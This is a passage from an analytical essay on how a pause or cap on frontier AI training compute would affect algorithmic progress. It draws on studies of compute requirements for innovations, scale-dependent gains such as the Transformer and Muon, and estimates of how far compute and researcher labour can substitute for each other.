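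That matches the pretraining rate, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the two measurements as agreeing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes this and attributes most of the fall in inference costs to distillation from steadily improving large models. If so, these savings would start to run out in a long freeze, once small models had learned most of what they could from the best existing ones. Cheaper chips would still lower the cost of running existing models.

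The effect of tools is the hardest to quantify. A model that can search the web or run code can do things it couldn't do alone, but there is no simple way to express this as a saving of training compute. Leaving tools out probably makes the estimates of remaining progress too low, at least for practical tasks.

### The assumption behind the example

Except in the last row of the table, the example assumes that algorithmic progress would continue at the same rate during the freeze. The historical record doesn't show whether it would, because researchers achieved that rate while compute was growing rapidly.

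Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make nearly the opposite assumption. In their model, efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is experiment compute, β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra compute speeds up the search. In the long run, efficiency can grow exponentially only if experiment compute does too. They chose this assumption partly for simplicity and call it contestable.

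If experiment compute in the example had also been growing fivefold a year and then froze, their equation gives an efficiency gain of 2.7 to 3.7 times over the two years, for λ between 0.5 and 1, instead of nine times. This is close to the last row of the table. But a training pause would not freeze experiment compute, so this is a pessimistic case for algorithmic progress.

The rate could also fall because some methods help mainly in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that a decade of improvements might raise efficiency only 20-fold at very small scales, not 22,000-fold. In an extreme model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), capabilities eventually stop rising if compute stops growing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) takes the more moderate view that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat,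 but that more investment in algorithms would offset part of the loss.

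## How much compute does it take to find a better algorithm?

Limiting compute would also slow the search for better algorithms if a typical discovery takes thousands of chips for months, but almost any research group could carry on through a pause if one machine can do the work in a few days.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, tried to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). (He is not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate.) He started from Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the best open models of their time, and their developers had published a lot of detail about them. He traced them back through their predecessors, five models in all, and listed 36 improvements to pretraining that the developers had used, leaving out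 famous ideas that never went into these models.

Barnett read the paper that introduced each innovation. He estimated the total operations by adding up the training compute of every model in the paper, including those trained only to test the effect of leaving out one component. He estimated the hardware capacity by adding up the speed of all the chips used, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). An H100 chip runs at roughly 1,000 TFLOP/s.

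| Innovation | What it does | Operations | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Lets a network process a whole text in parallel | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides the data that an optimiser stores among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes the same result with less traffic to and from memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Show how to divide compute between model size and training data | 1.05 × 10²³ | Unknown |
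| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10²³ | Unknown |

ZeRO shows why Barnett needed both measures. It leaves the mathematics of training unchanged, so its inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check that the result was still good, but they had to run it on the equivalent of 50 H100s to see whether it was fast. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they didn't require training a whole model to check its quality.

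Among the other 27 innovations, the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. The capacity of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. Barnett summarizes both rates as a doubling every year. The computing power a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

This growth in compute doesn't prove that good ideas were getting harder to find. People with more chips tend to run bigger experiments whether or not they need to, and Barnett found that operations and hardware rose together. The largest training runs, which a pause would stop, grew faster, at about fivefold a year, so the experiments behind new methods were getting smaller relative to them.

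### What a cap would have blocked

Barnett then checked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under various compute limits. A limit equal to the compute used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, would still have allowed about half of them, and so would a limit of 8 H100 chips. He concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

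A training pause would be much less strict than either limit. Multi-token prediction, the innovation on the list that required the most compute, took as many operations as the group of 128 chips described earlier could perform in three and a half months. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 25 to 125 times as many. A pause that stopped only runs of GPT-4o's size would have allowed the published experiments behind all 36 innovations.

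In the GPT-2 test, Barnett compared the limit with the total compute used for all the experiments in a paper. Applying the same limit to each training run would have blocked fewer innovations.

However, the share of innovations that fit under the GPT-2 limit has fallen over time. According to the numbers in Barnett's appendix, 13 of the 15 innovations from before 2022 fit under it, as do 8 of the 13 from 2022 and 2023, but none of the 8 from 2024. Introducing the GPT-2 limit now might therefore block far more than half of new methods. The same check isn't possible for the hardware limit, because Barnett had no hardware figures for 13 innovations, including all of those from 2024.

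However, the innovations from 2024 are an unrepresentative sample. Five of the eight came from DeepSeek itself and one from the team behind Llama 3. These developers had large clusters and good reason to test a method at close to the size of the model they were about to build. If outsiders published a method in 2024 that took little compute to develop, developers had little time to use it in a model released that year.

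If the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation would take about 1,000 H100s. Excluding innovations that need a negligible number of operations, the median would be about 10²⁴ operations. Barnett thinks that caps at that level might slow progress, although they would be a hundredth to a tenth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

### What the count leaves out

Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, which leaves out failed attempts and early explorations, so his figures are a lower bound on the compute they used. The researchers could still have managed with less than his figures, since people who are short of chips run smaller experiments and give up on bad ideas sooner.

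Counting the missing failures would change the results only moderately. If every innovation took ten times the reported operations, the number that fit under the GPT-2 limit would fall from 21 to 15. If every innovation took a hundred times as many, 12 would still fit. The number falls slowly because the innovations vary so much in compute, with the largest using about 200,000 times as many operations as the smallest one that could be measured. Failures also tend to be many separate runs, which use up a research budget without adding up to a single frontier run.

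A bigger problem is that Barnett's count doesn't weight innovations by value. The Transformer counts as much as SentencePiece, a tool for splitting text into tokens, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Weighting could change the result in either direction, because the Transformer fits easily under the GPT-2 limit, while the Chinchilla scaling laws, which showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data, exceed it about 50-fold. Barnett leaves this to future work. He also treats each innovation separately, although blocking one might have prevented others that built on it.

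The choice of models is another limitation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep many of their methods secret, and their discoveries may have needed larger experiments than the published discoveries did. Post-training is also missing, although recent progress has relied on it heavily. Barnett suggests that post-training experiments may have needed less compute than pretraining experiments, but that this may not last as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

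Finally, the 36 methods include only those that someone judged good enough to put into a large and expensive model, and the count mostly leaves out the tests behind that decision. Fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, is an exception. The original experiments took 6.6 × 10²² operations, and DeepSeek's own tests of the method later took even more, 8.6 × 10²².

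### Ideas on paper and tests on machines

A shortage of compute hinders testing a method much more than proposing one. Barnett marks 13 of the 36 innovations as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced. For these, a proof can show that the method gives the right answer, so researchers only have to measure its speed. For most of the others, there can be mathematical reasons to expect a change to help, but researchers have to train models to find out whether it does.

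The Transformer involved both kinds of work. Before it, the best translation systems mostly used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) replaced recurrence with self-attention, which relates every word to every other word at once. They could compare the two designs on paper. For a sentence of n words, each represented by d numbers, a recurrent layer needs n × d² operations, ignoring constant factors, in n sequential steps. A self-attention layer needs n² × d operations, and the number of sequential steps doesn't depend on the sentence's length. With 50 words and d = 512, the value in their smaller model, self-attention needs about a tenth of the operations and can do far more of them in parallel.

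They also used a short calculation to fix a problem with self-attention, which scores how relevant one word is to another by multiplying two lists of k numbers pairwise and adding up the products. If the numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum has variance k. Long lists therefore produce large scores, which the researchers suspected made learning almost stop. Dividing each score by √k keeps the variance at 1.

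They couldn't work out from either calculation whether the network would translate well, so they trained it on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The smaller model took 12 hours and the larger one 3.5 days. The larger model scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, at least two points more than any earlier system. Training it took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 30% of what the best earlier system had taken. All the experiments that Barnett counted for the paper would now take about four hours on eight H100s.

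According to a footnote in the paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, Noam Shazeer proposed several of the main components, including the scaled scores, and Niki Parmar "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants". Barnett's total probably leaves out many of those variants, since he could count only what the paper reported. The paper also tested the design only on translation and grammatical parsing. Researchers needed much larger models to find out that the same design would work for something like GPT-4.

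### Muon

A more recent example is Muon, an idea that went from a tiny test to use in a very large model. Muon is an optimiser, a rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training data. Most developers had long used Adam or its variant AdamW.

The parameters in a layer of a network form a grid of numbers, or matrix, and so do the changes to them. An ordinary update makes large changes in a few directions and tiny ones in the rest. Any update matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the size of the change in each direction. Muon evens out the changes by using UVᵀ instead, which makes all the sizes equal to one. Working out U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

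Keller Jordan introduced the optimiser Muon in 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100s. According to the record table in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes that October. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that contestants had reached 3 minutes by January 2025 with the help of many other improvements, and later 2 minutes and 20 seconds. Each run takes little compute, but the contest is a fairly strict test because contestants have to beat a record that others have already worked hard to improve. Researchers who publish a new optimiser often compare it with a badly tuned version of the old one.

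The Chinese developer Moonshot AI then tried Muon on larger models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon's advantage shrank as models and training data grew. Some parameters kept growing until the chips' number format could no longer represent them precisely. The researchers solved this with weight decay, an old technique that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. They tested it by training a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, a run about 120 times the size of the record-setting one.

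They solved another problem mostly by calculation. In a matrix with A rows and B columns, the squares of all the entries in Muon's update add up to the smaller of A and B. The average square is therefore 1/max(A, B), so a typical entry is 1/32 in a square matrix 1,024 wide but 1/128 in one 16,384 wide. Without a correction, larger matrices would learn too slowly. Multiplying each update by √max(A, B) makes the typical entry the same size in every matrix.

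With both corrections, Muon needed about 52% of the operations that AdamW needed for the same performance. This is Moonshot's own measurement. A 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, cited in the reading notes *Muon*, found a gain of only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight and the much larger Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that plain Muon made training unstable, so the developers added another correction to limit the attention scores. Whenever the largest score exceeds a threshold, the software scales down the parameters that produce it.

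| Run | Approximate operations | Time on 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Contest record, October 2024 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 minutes |
| Test of weight decay | 5 × 10²⁰ | 3 hours |
| Moonlight | 1 × 10²³ | 4 weeks |
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Over 2 years |

The operation counts in the table are rough calculations from chip speeds or from model sizes and token counts. All four runs were smaller than GPT-4o's, so a pause on runs of GPT-4o's size would not have interrupted Muon's development. A limit at GPT-2's level would have allowed the contest and the test of weight decay, but neither of the two large models. Researchers would then have had a promising optimiser without knowing that it needed another correction before it could train Kimi K2.

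*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as two other leading models whose developers have since used Muon. Researchers still disagree about why it works. The usual explanation is that making all directions equal stops a few of them from dominating what the model learns. But *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that random sizes, or even the original sizes inverted, work just as well as equal ones. Liu and colleagues had already noticed that ten rounds of multiplication make the sizes more nearly equal than five do, but don't produce a better model. Developers adopted Muon because it did well in tests, and a better theory would not necessarily have led anyone to it.

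Tests at large scale can mislead too. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to circumstances that happened to suit Muon. The matrices in Kimi K2 are mostly small, so Muon's extra multiplication takes little compute. Muon also suited the way Moonshot divided the work among chips and, by chance, the training software of the time, which has since changed. A developer with a different setup could have tried the same optimiser, found it too slow and dropped it.

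## Do methods found at small scale work at large scale?

During a training pause, researchers would have to judge new methods by how well they work in models below the frontier. If a method that halves the compute needed to train a small model also halves it for a large one, small experiments are almost as informative as large ones, and researchers could keep finding ways to reduce compute for as long as the pause lasted. But the advantage of the Muon optimizer shrank as models grew, and some other methods become more useful with size. Researchers who could test only small models would therefore overrate some methods and discard others that would help large models.

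### Gains at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to separate methods that help at every scale from methods that help mainly at large scale. They used a measure called *compute-equivalent gain*, which comes from the 2023 study of post-training by Davidson and others:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs

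A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute as the old one to reach the same performance, and a gain below 1 means it needs more.

They trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, using nanoGPT, a simple program for training such models. Every run lasted 50,000 steps. They then counted how many steps each modified model needed to reach the unmodified model's final loss. For example, with layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range, the smaller model needed only about 27,000 steps, a 1.84-fold gain. If a modified model never reached that loss, they instead counted how many steps the unmodified model needed to match the modified model's best loss.

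| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the distance between words) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (compares each word with only some of the others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The first three rows support the view that research could continue without large runs, because anyone with a few chips could find these gains. But the combined gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model only doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues class these methods as independent of scale. The two sizes are too close together to show whether the gain would level off or disappear as models grow further.

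The opposite happened with multi-query attention, which changes how a model's attention layers store data. Each layer has several parts, called heads, that compare words in parallel, and multi-query attention makes them share some of the data they would otherwise store separately. This made training clearly less efficient in the smaller model but made little difference in the larger one. A researcher who tried it only on the smaller model would have had good reason to drop it. However, developers adopted it mainly because it speeds up the finished model, which an experiment on training efficiency would not measure at any scale. In the original 2019 tests, it sped up one part of the finished model's work by about 12 times.

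The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. With sparse attention, its loss was 3.42, better than the unmodified model's 3.54. By the paper's definition, the gain should then be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96. The figures for multi-query attention conflict in the same way. The gains may therefore increase more with model size than the table suggests, but the experiment is weak evidence of how much they increase.

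### Two curves that cross

A small test can give the wrong answer even when nobody makes a mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose researchers can reduce only part of a model's loss. With the old method, that part is 1.00 after 10¹⁸ operations and falls by 10% every time compute grows tenfold. With the new method, it is 1.05 at that scale but falls by 12% with each tenfold increase.

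| Operations | Reducible loss, old method | Reducible loss, new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 10²² | 0.66 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.53 | 0.49 | 6.6 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.43 | 0.38 | 17 |

The curves cross at about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Below that, the old method is more efficient, and at 10¹⁸ operations it would match the new method's loss with a third of the compute. At 10²⁶ operations, the old method would need 17 times as much compute to match the new one. The two methods' losses never differ by much, but loss falls so slowly with compute that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

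### From older networks to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this pattern in the history of language models. They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. Most of the components they tested, such as activation functions and optimisers, gave gains of less than 2x. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from switching to the Transformer, predicts a total of 21.7x, but a small model with all the changes gained only 7.9x.

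They then trained models of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see how the gains changed with compute. The Transformer's advantage over the previous leading design, a recurrent network called the LSTM (long short-term memory), grew with scale. At about 10¹⁵ operations, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach the same loss. At a lower loss, which took the Transformer nearly 30 times as much compute to reach, the LSTM needed 29 times as much as the Transformer. The curves for the modern Transformer and for one without four later improvements were almost parallel, so those improvements were worth about the same at every size.

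Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives this reconstruction:

- The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a gain of 352.
- A better division of compute between model size and training data, from the Chinchilla scaling laws, adds a factor of 3.7.
- All the improvements whose benefit does not depend on scale add a factor of 2.6.

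Together these changes give a reconstructed gain of about 3,360-fold. On a log scale, the first two account for 88% of it. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain for roughly the same period. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, smaller innovations or errors in their own curves could explain the difference.

The total is much less certain than that percentage suggests. The 2023 budget is roughly 100,000 times the compute of the largest experiments, so a small error in the slope of a curve becomes a very large one when the curve is extended that far. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed where the researchers had measured them. The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because people have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone has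 done the same for LSTMs. However, the same two changes accounted for most of the gain under all the variations the researchers tried.

This matters for a pause because part of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from growth in compute. Suppose developers had adopted one improved kind of Transformer and then discovered nothing more. As they trained larger models, the gain over an LSTM would still have grown by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary Transformer would have stayed at a factor of 2. Someone who measured progress against the LSTM would have reported that algorithms were steadily improving, and this measured improvement would have stopped if training compute had stopped growing.

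The estimate above for a two-year freeze assumed that efficiency would keep tripling every year. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought estimated that efficiency had doubled about every 7 months while compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months for models trained with a constant 10¹⁸ operations. At the slower rate, effective compute would rise 3.6-fold during the freeze instead of ninefold. About 24% of normal progress would remain, and the freeze would cause a delay of 1.5 years instead of 1.2.

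Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the Transformer. Without it, efficiency at 10¹⁸ operations would have improved far more slowly. Progress during a freeze might therefore be close to zero for years and then jump if someone found a comparable design. Forethought adds that progress could be faster or slower than the past suggests, because different methods may be useful at the scale of today's models.

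### Use and discovery

Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could slow both the discovery and the use of better algorithms, though their evidence is stronger for use. If a method saves more compute in larger models, developers who can't train larger models miss the extra savings. But during a training pause they would keep the savings they already get at the current frontier, and they could get the extra savings as soon as larger runs were legal again.

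It is less clear whether limits would also slow discovery, because the paper's main example isn't a case of a good method looking bad in a small test. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the Transformer cross at around 10¹³ operations, far below anything the researchers measured. At 10¹⁵ operations, which an H100 at full speed performs in about a second, the Transformer was already far ahead. Researchers who ran only a small test would have badly underestimated the Transformer, but they wouldn't have rejected it.

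A large gain is easier to notice than a modest one. A new method usually competes with an old one that people have tuned for years, and its first implementation may be poor. Forethought imagines a world where nobody discovered the Transformer until 2026. Even a terrible implementation would beat an LSTM by perhaps a factor of 100, instead of 1,000 for a good one, so somebody would notice. On this view, more compute partly makes up for a lack of judgement about which ideas to pursue, and a cap on compute makes that judgement more important.

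Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data gave a gain of 12, and better recipes gave a gain of 3.7. They warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Forethought cites a study claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If that is right, the gains from much of the data work that could continue during a pause would shrink when large runs resume.

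Patel and Han also think their test undervalues research on models. Much of that research made large runs possible, for example by stopping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Small runs don't have these problems, so they can't show whether a method solves them.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Researchers know that methods behave differently at different scales, so they rarely rely on a single small test. In the invented example, tests at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations would show gains of 0.34, 0.56 and 0.92. The new method would do worse than the old one in every test, but the trend would suggest that it was about to overtake it.

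A *scaling law* is a formula that describes such a trend. Researchers fit it to a series of small runs and use it to predict the loss of a larger one. The curves of Gundlach and colleagues explained at least 98% of the variation within the range of their experiments.

Researchers also need to choose settings for the larger run. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and its best value changes with the size of the model. Trying many values in a frontier run would be far too expensive, so researchers use *hyperparameter transfer*, in which they find good settings for small models and use them to work out the settings for a larger one. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model widths, using only 5% of the usual amount of training text, and fitted a formula to the best rate at each width. Moonshot did something similar by calculating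 a correction for the size of Muon's matrices.

Companies combine these techniques with tests of increasing size. Sanderson and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who said in February 2025 that the company's researchers look at many ideas, keep those that seem to work at small scale, try them at medium scale and then move those that still work to larger experiments. A training pause would remove only the last of these steps.

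Tom Davidson has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though there are fewer frontier-scale runs. Josephson (2025), who worked on the nanoGPT experiments, calls this a fair point in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* but replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to the training of GPT-4, but it uses far more compute than most independent researchers can get. He thinks a company can probably learn enough from such medium-sized experiments to spot a method that helps at large scale. This is a good answer to the claim that algorithms need little compute, but it also implies that a pause on frontier runs alone would still allow the most useful experiments.

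Extrapolation has failed badly at least once. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws and recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that model size and training data should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. According to the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, following the older advice wasted about a fifth of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and nearly three-quarters at 1.3 × 10²² operations.

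Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. But he had also left some parameters out of his count and used the same warm-up length for every model. A more careful team might have avoided both mistakes without extra compute.

Bad settings can also make a method look worse than it is. Researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent, a simple older optimiser, was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, but a 2025 study found only a small gap with the right settings. A new method that fails in a small test may be bad, or researchers may not have found the settings it needs. During a pause, they would at least have more time to look for them.

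### Chain-of-thought reasoning

Most scaling laws predict loss, and the hardest methods to judge in advance may be those whose benefit doesn't appear in the loss. An important example is chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step working of models such as o1. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes how it became useful, tracking OpenAI's models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss. On the company's internal code, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. At GPT-4's level, the model could use chains of thought productively, which led OpenAI to train for the ability directly and build its reasoning models.

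Pachocki says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. He also notes that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, although it greatly improves what the model can do. Researchers could therefore have predicted GPT-4's loss perfectly without knowing that chain-of-thought reasoning would become worthwhile with GPT-4.

The idea of having a model reason step by step took little compute and was already public by early 2022, when researchers had published work on chain-of-thought prompting. Training a model to reason is harder than prompting it to, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If one attempt in five succeeds, the model will solve 97% of the problems at least once, and training can reinforce the successful attempts. If only one in 10,000 succeeds, it will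 learn nothing from more than 99% of the problems. Forethought notes several studies in which this kind of training stopped improving small models much earlier than large ones, but considers the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

The effect of a pause depends heavily on when it begins. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates the first results that made OpenAI confident about scaling up reasoning training to mid-2023. If developers had stopped at GPT-3.5, they might not have seen a reason to try. But the open letter of March 2023 asked them to pause only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, and a six-month pause would have lasted until September. OpenAI could probably have obtained the same results during that pause, as long as its experiments didn't need a model more powerful than GPT-4.

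Much of the later progress didn't depend on a better pretrained model either. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz points to a chart in which log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. He also mentions doubts about the chart, including a change in how the models split text into tokens, which may have hidden some improvement in pretraining. But OpenAI was free to use more compute for post-training throughout this period, and a stricter rule might have prevented that.

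### Cheap to find, costly to recognise

Barnett found that about half of 36 innovations needed little compute. This is compatible with the evidence above, because showing that an idea works in a large model can still take a lot of compute, and that evidence often came later, from someone else's run.

The two largest changes in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the Transformer and the switch from Kaplan's scaling advice to Chinchilla's, are far apart on Barnett's list. The Chinchilla study took about 2,600 times as many operations as the work on the Transformer, because its purpose was to find out what happens as models grow. A strict cap would have allowed the work on the Transformer but might have left developers following Kaplan's advice for longer.

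How much researchers would miss therefore depends on how far below the frontier a rule limits their training runs. In the invented example, where the frontier run uses 10²⁶ operations, a developer limited to 10²⁵ would measure a gain of 11 instead of 17 and would still keep the new method. A developer limited to 10²⁰ would find the new method slightly worse than the old one and would have to trust that the trend would continue at larger scales. Under either limit, researchers could miss a method that becomes useful only in models more capable than any that exist, as chain-of-thought reasoning apparently became useful only with GPT-4.

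## Would researchers work more slowly without large training runs?

A training pause would leave AI companies with all their researchers and chips, while a cap on total compute would take chips away or at least stop companies from adding more. How much either rule slows research depends on how much compute researchers need for their experiments, and on whether more people or more careful thought can make up for a shortage.

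### Researchers and chips

Economists study trade-offs like this with a *production function*, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. For AI research, the inputs are experiment compute, K, and researchers' labour, L. A widely used formula is:

output = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At an elasticity of zero, neither can replace the other, so hiring more researchers doesn't help if they have no chips. At higher elasticities, researchers can make up for some of the missing compute by choosing their experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. Economists call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above one, which means that researchers with no compute would still get something done. If it is below one, the inputs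 are complements, and researchers with no compute would get nothing done.

The table shows research output as a share of its normal level when compute changes but the number of researchers stays the same, with both inputs weighted equally.

| Elasticity | 11% more compute | Half the compute | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 105% | 73% | 43% |
| 1 | 105% | 71% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 105% | 67% | 18% |
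| 0 | 100% | 50% | 10% |

The elasticity makes little difference when compute changes slightly, but after a tenfold cut in compute, researchers get more than four times as much done with an elasticity of 2 as with an elasticity of zero.

Equal weights may overstate labour's contribution to research. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up 59% to 75% of what AI companies spend on research, and use two-thirds as its weight. With that weight, a tenfold cut in compute leaves 30% of output at an elasticity of 2, 22% at 1 and 14% at 0.5. Using spending shares as weights assumes that companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes to research. That may not be true of companies that also buy chips to serve customers or prepare for growth.

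### What the companies' spending shows

Nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research until recently. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which noted the lack of one and used an estimate for manufacturing instead.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute can replace researchers' labour. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. For example, if the elasticity of substitution were 2.58, a company would use six times as much compute per researcher when the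 relative price of compute halved. If it were 0.5, the company would use only 1.4 times as much.

The main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes them strong substitutes. If the two have equal weights in the production function, a tenfold cut in compute with labour unchanged would leave 46% of research output.

But a fixed amount of compute buys less useful information if researchers need to test ideas near the size of the largest models, because those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version of the formula, which replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

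experiments = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x accounts for extrapolation from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier's size is good enough, x is 1,000. Chips got cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that one of these experiments became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. Companies still shifted their spending from labour towards compute, which suggests that labour couldn't replace the experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, a tenfold cut in compute would leave only 10% of output.

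The data can't show which version is right, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had almost no information on research compute. They took one report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs they wanted to study. They acknowledge that their estimate of research compute in particular could be badly wrong.

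The ratio is also doubtful. Wu, a co-author of both studies, later estimated with Denain that OpenAI spent over nine times as much on other research and development compute in 2024 as on final training runs. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of training and research. The difference wouldn't affect the estimated elasticity if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

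The main estimate isn't very stable either. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price of compute, in effect treating better algorithms as a further price cut, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below one means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes. With a standard error of 0.10, the adjusted estimate is also compatible with an elasticity of one. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

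A low elasticity in the second version would be less of a problem for researchers during a training pause than it sounds, because the pause stops training compute from growing while research compute can keep growing as companies install more chips. A company could then run more near-frontier experiments each year, provided the rule allowed experiments of the necessary size. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls it unclear whether experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. That uncertainty matters less while frontier runs aren't growing, although researchers preparing for much larger runs after the pause would still want larger tests.

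When research output falls, algorithmic progress also slows by a smaller proportion. Whitfill and Wu raise research output to a power of at most one, because doubling the effort may not double the rate of discovery if people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. If the power is 0.5, a fall in output to 32% of normal slows progress to 56% of its normal rate.

### What researchers expect

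Surveys suggest that compute matters, but most haven't asked about a pause. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) asked AI experts how unlimited compute would affect the rate of progress, and 51.2% expected it to at least double. This is only weak evidence about the effect of a shortage.

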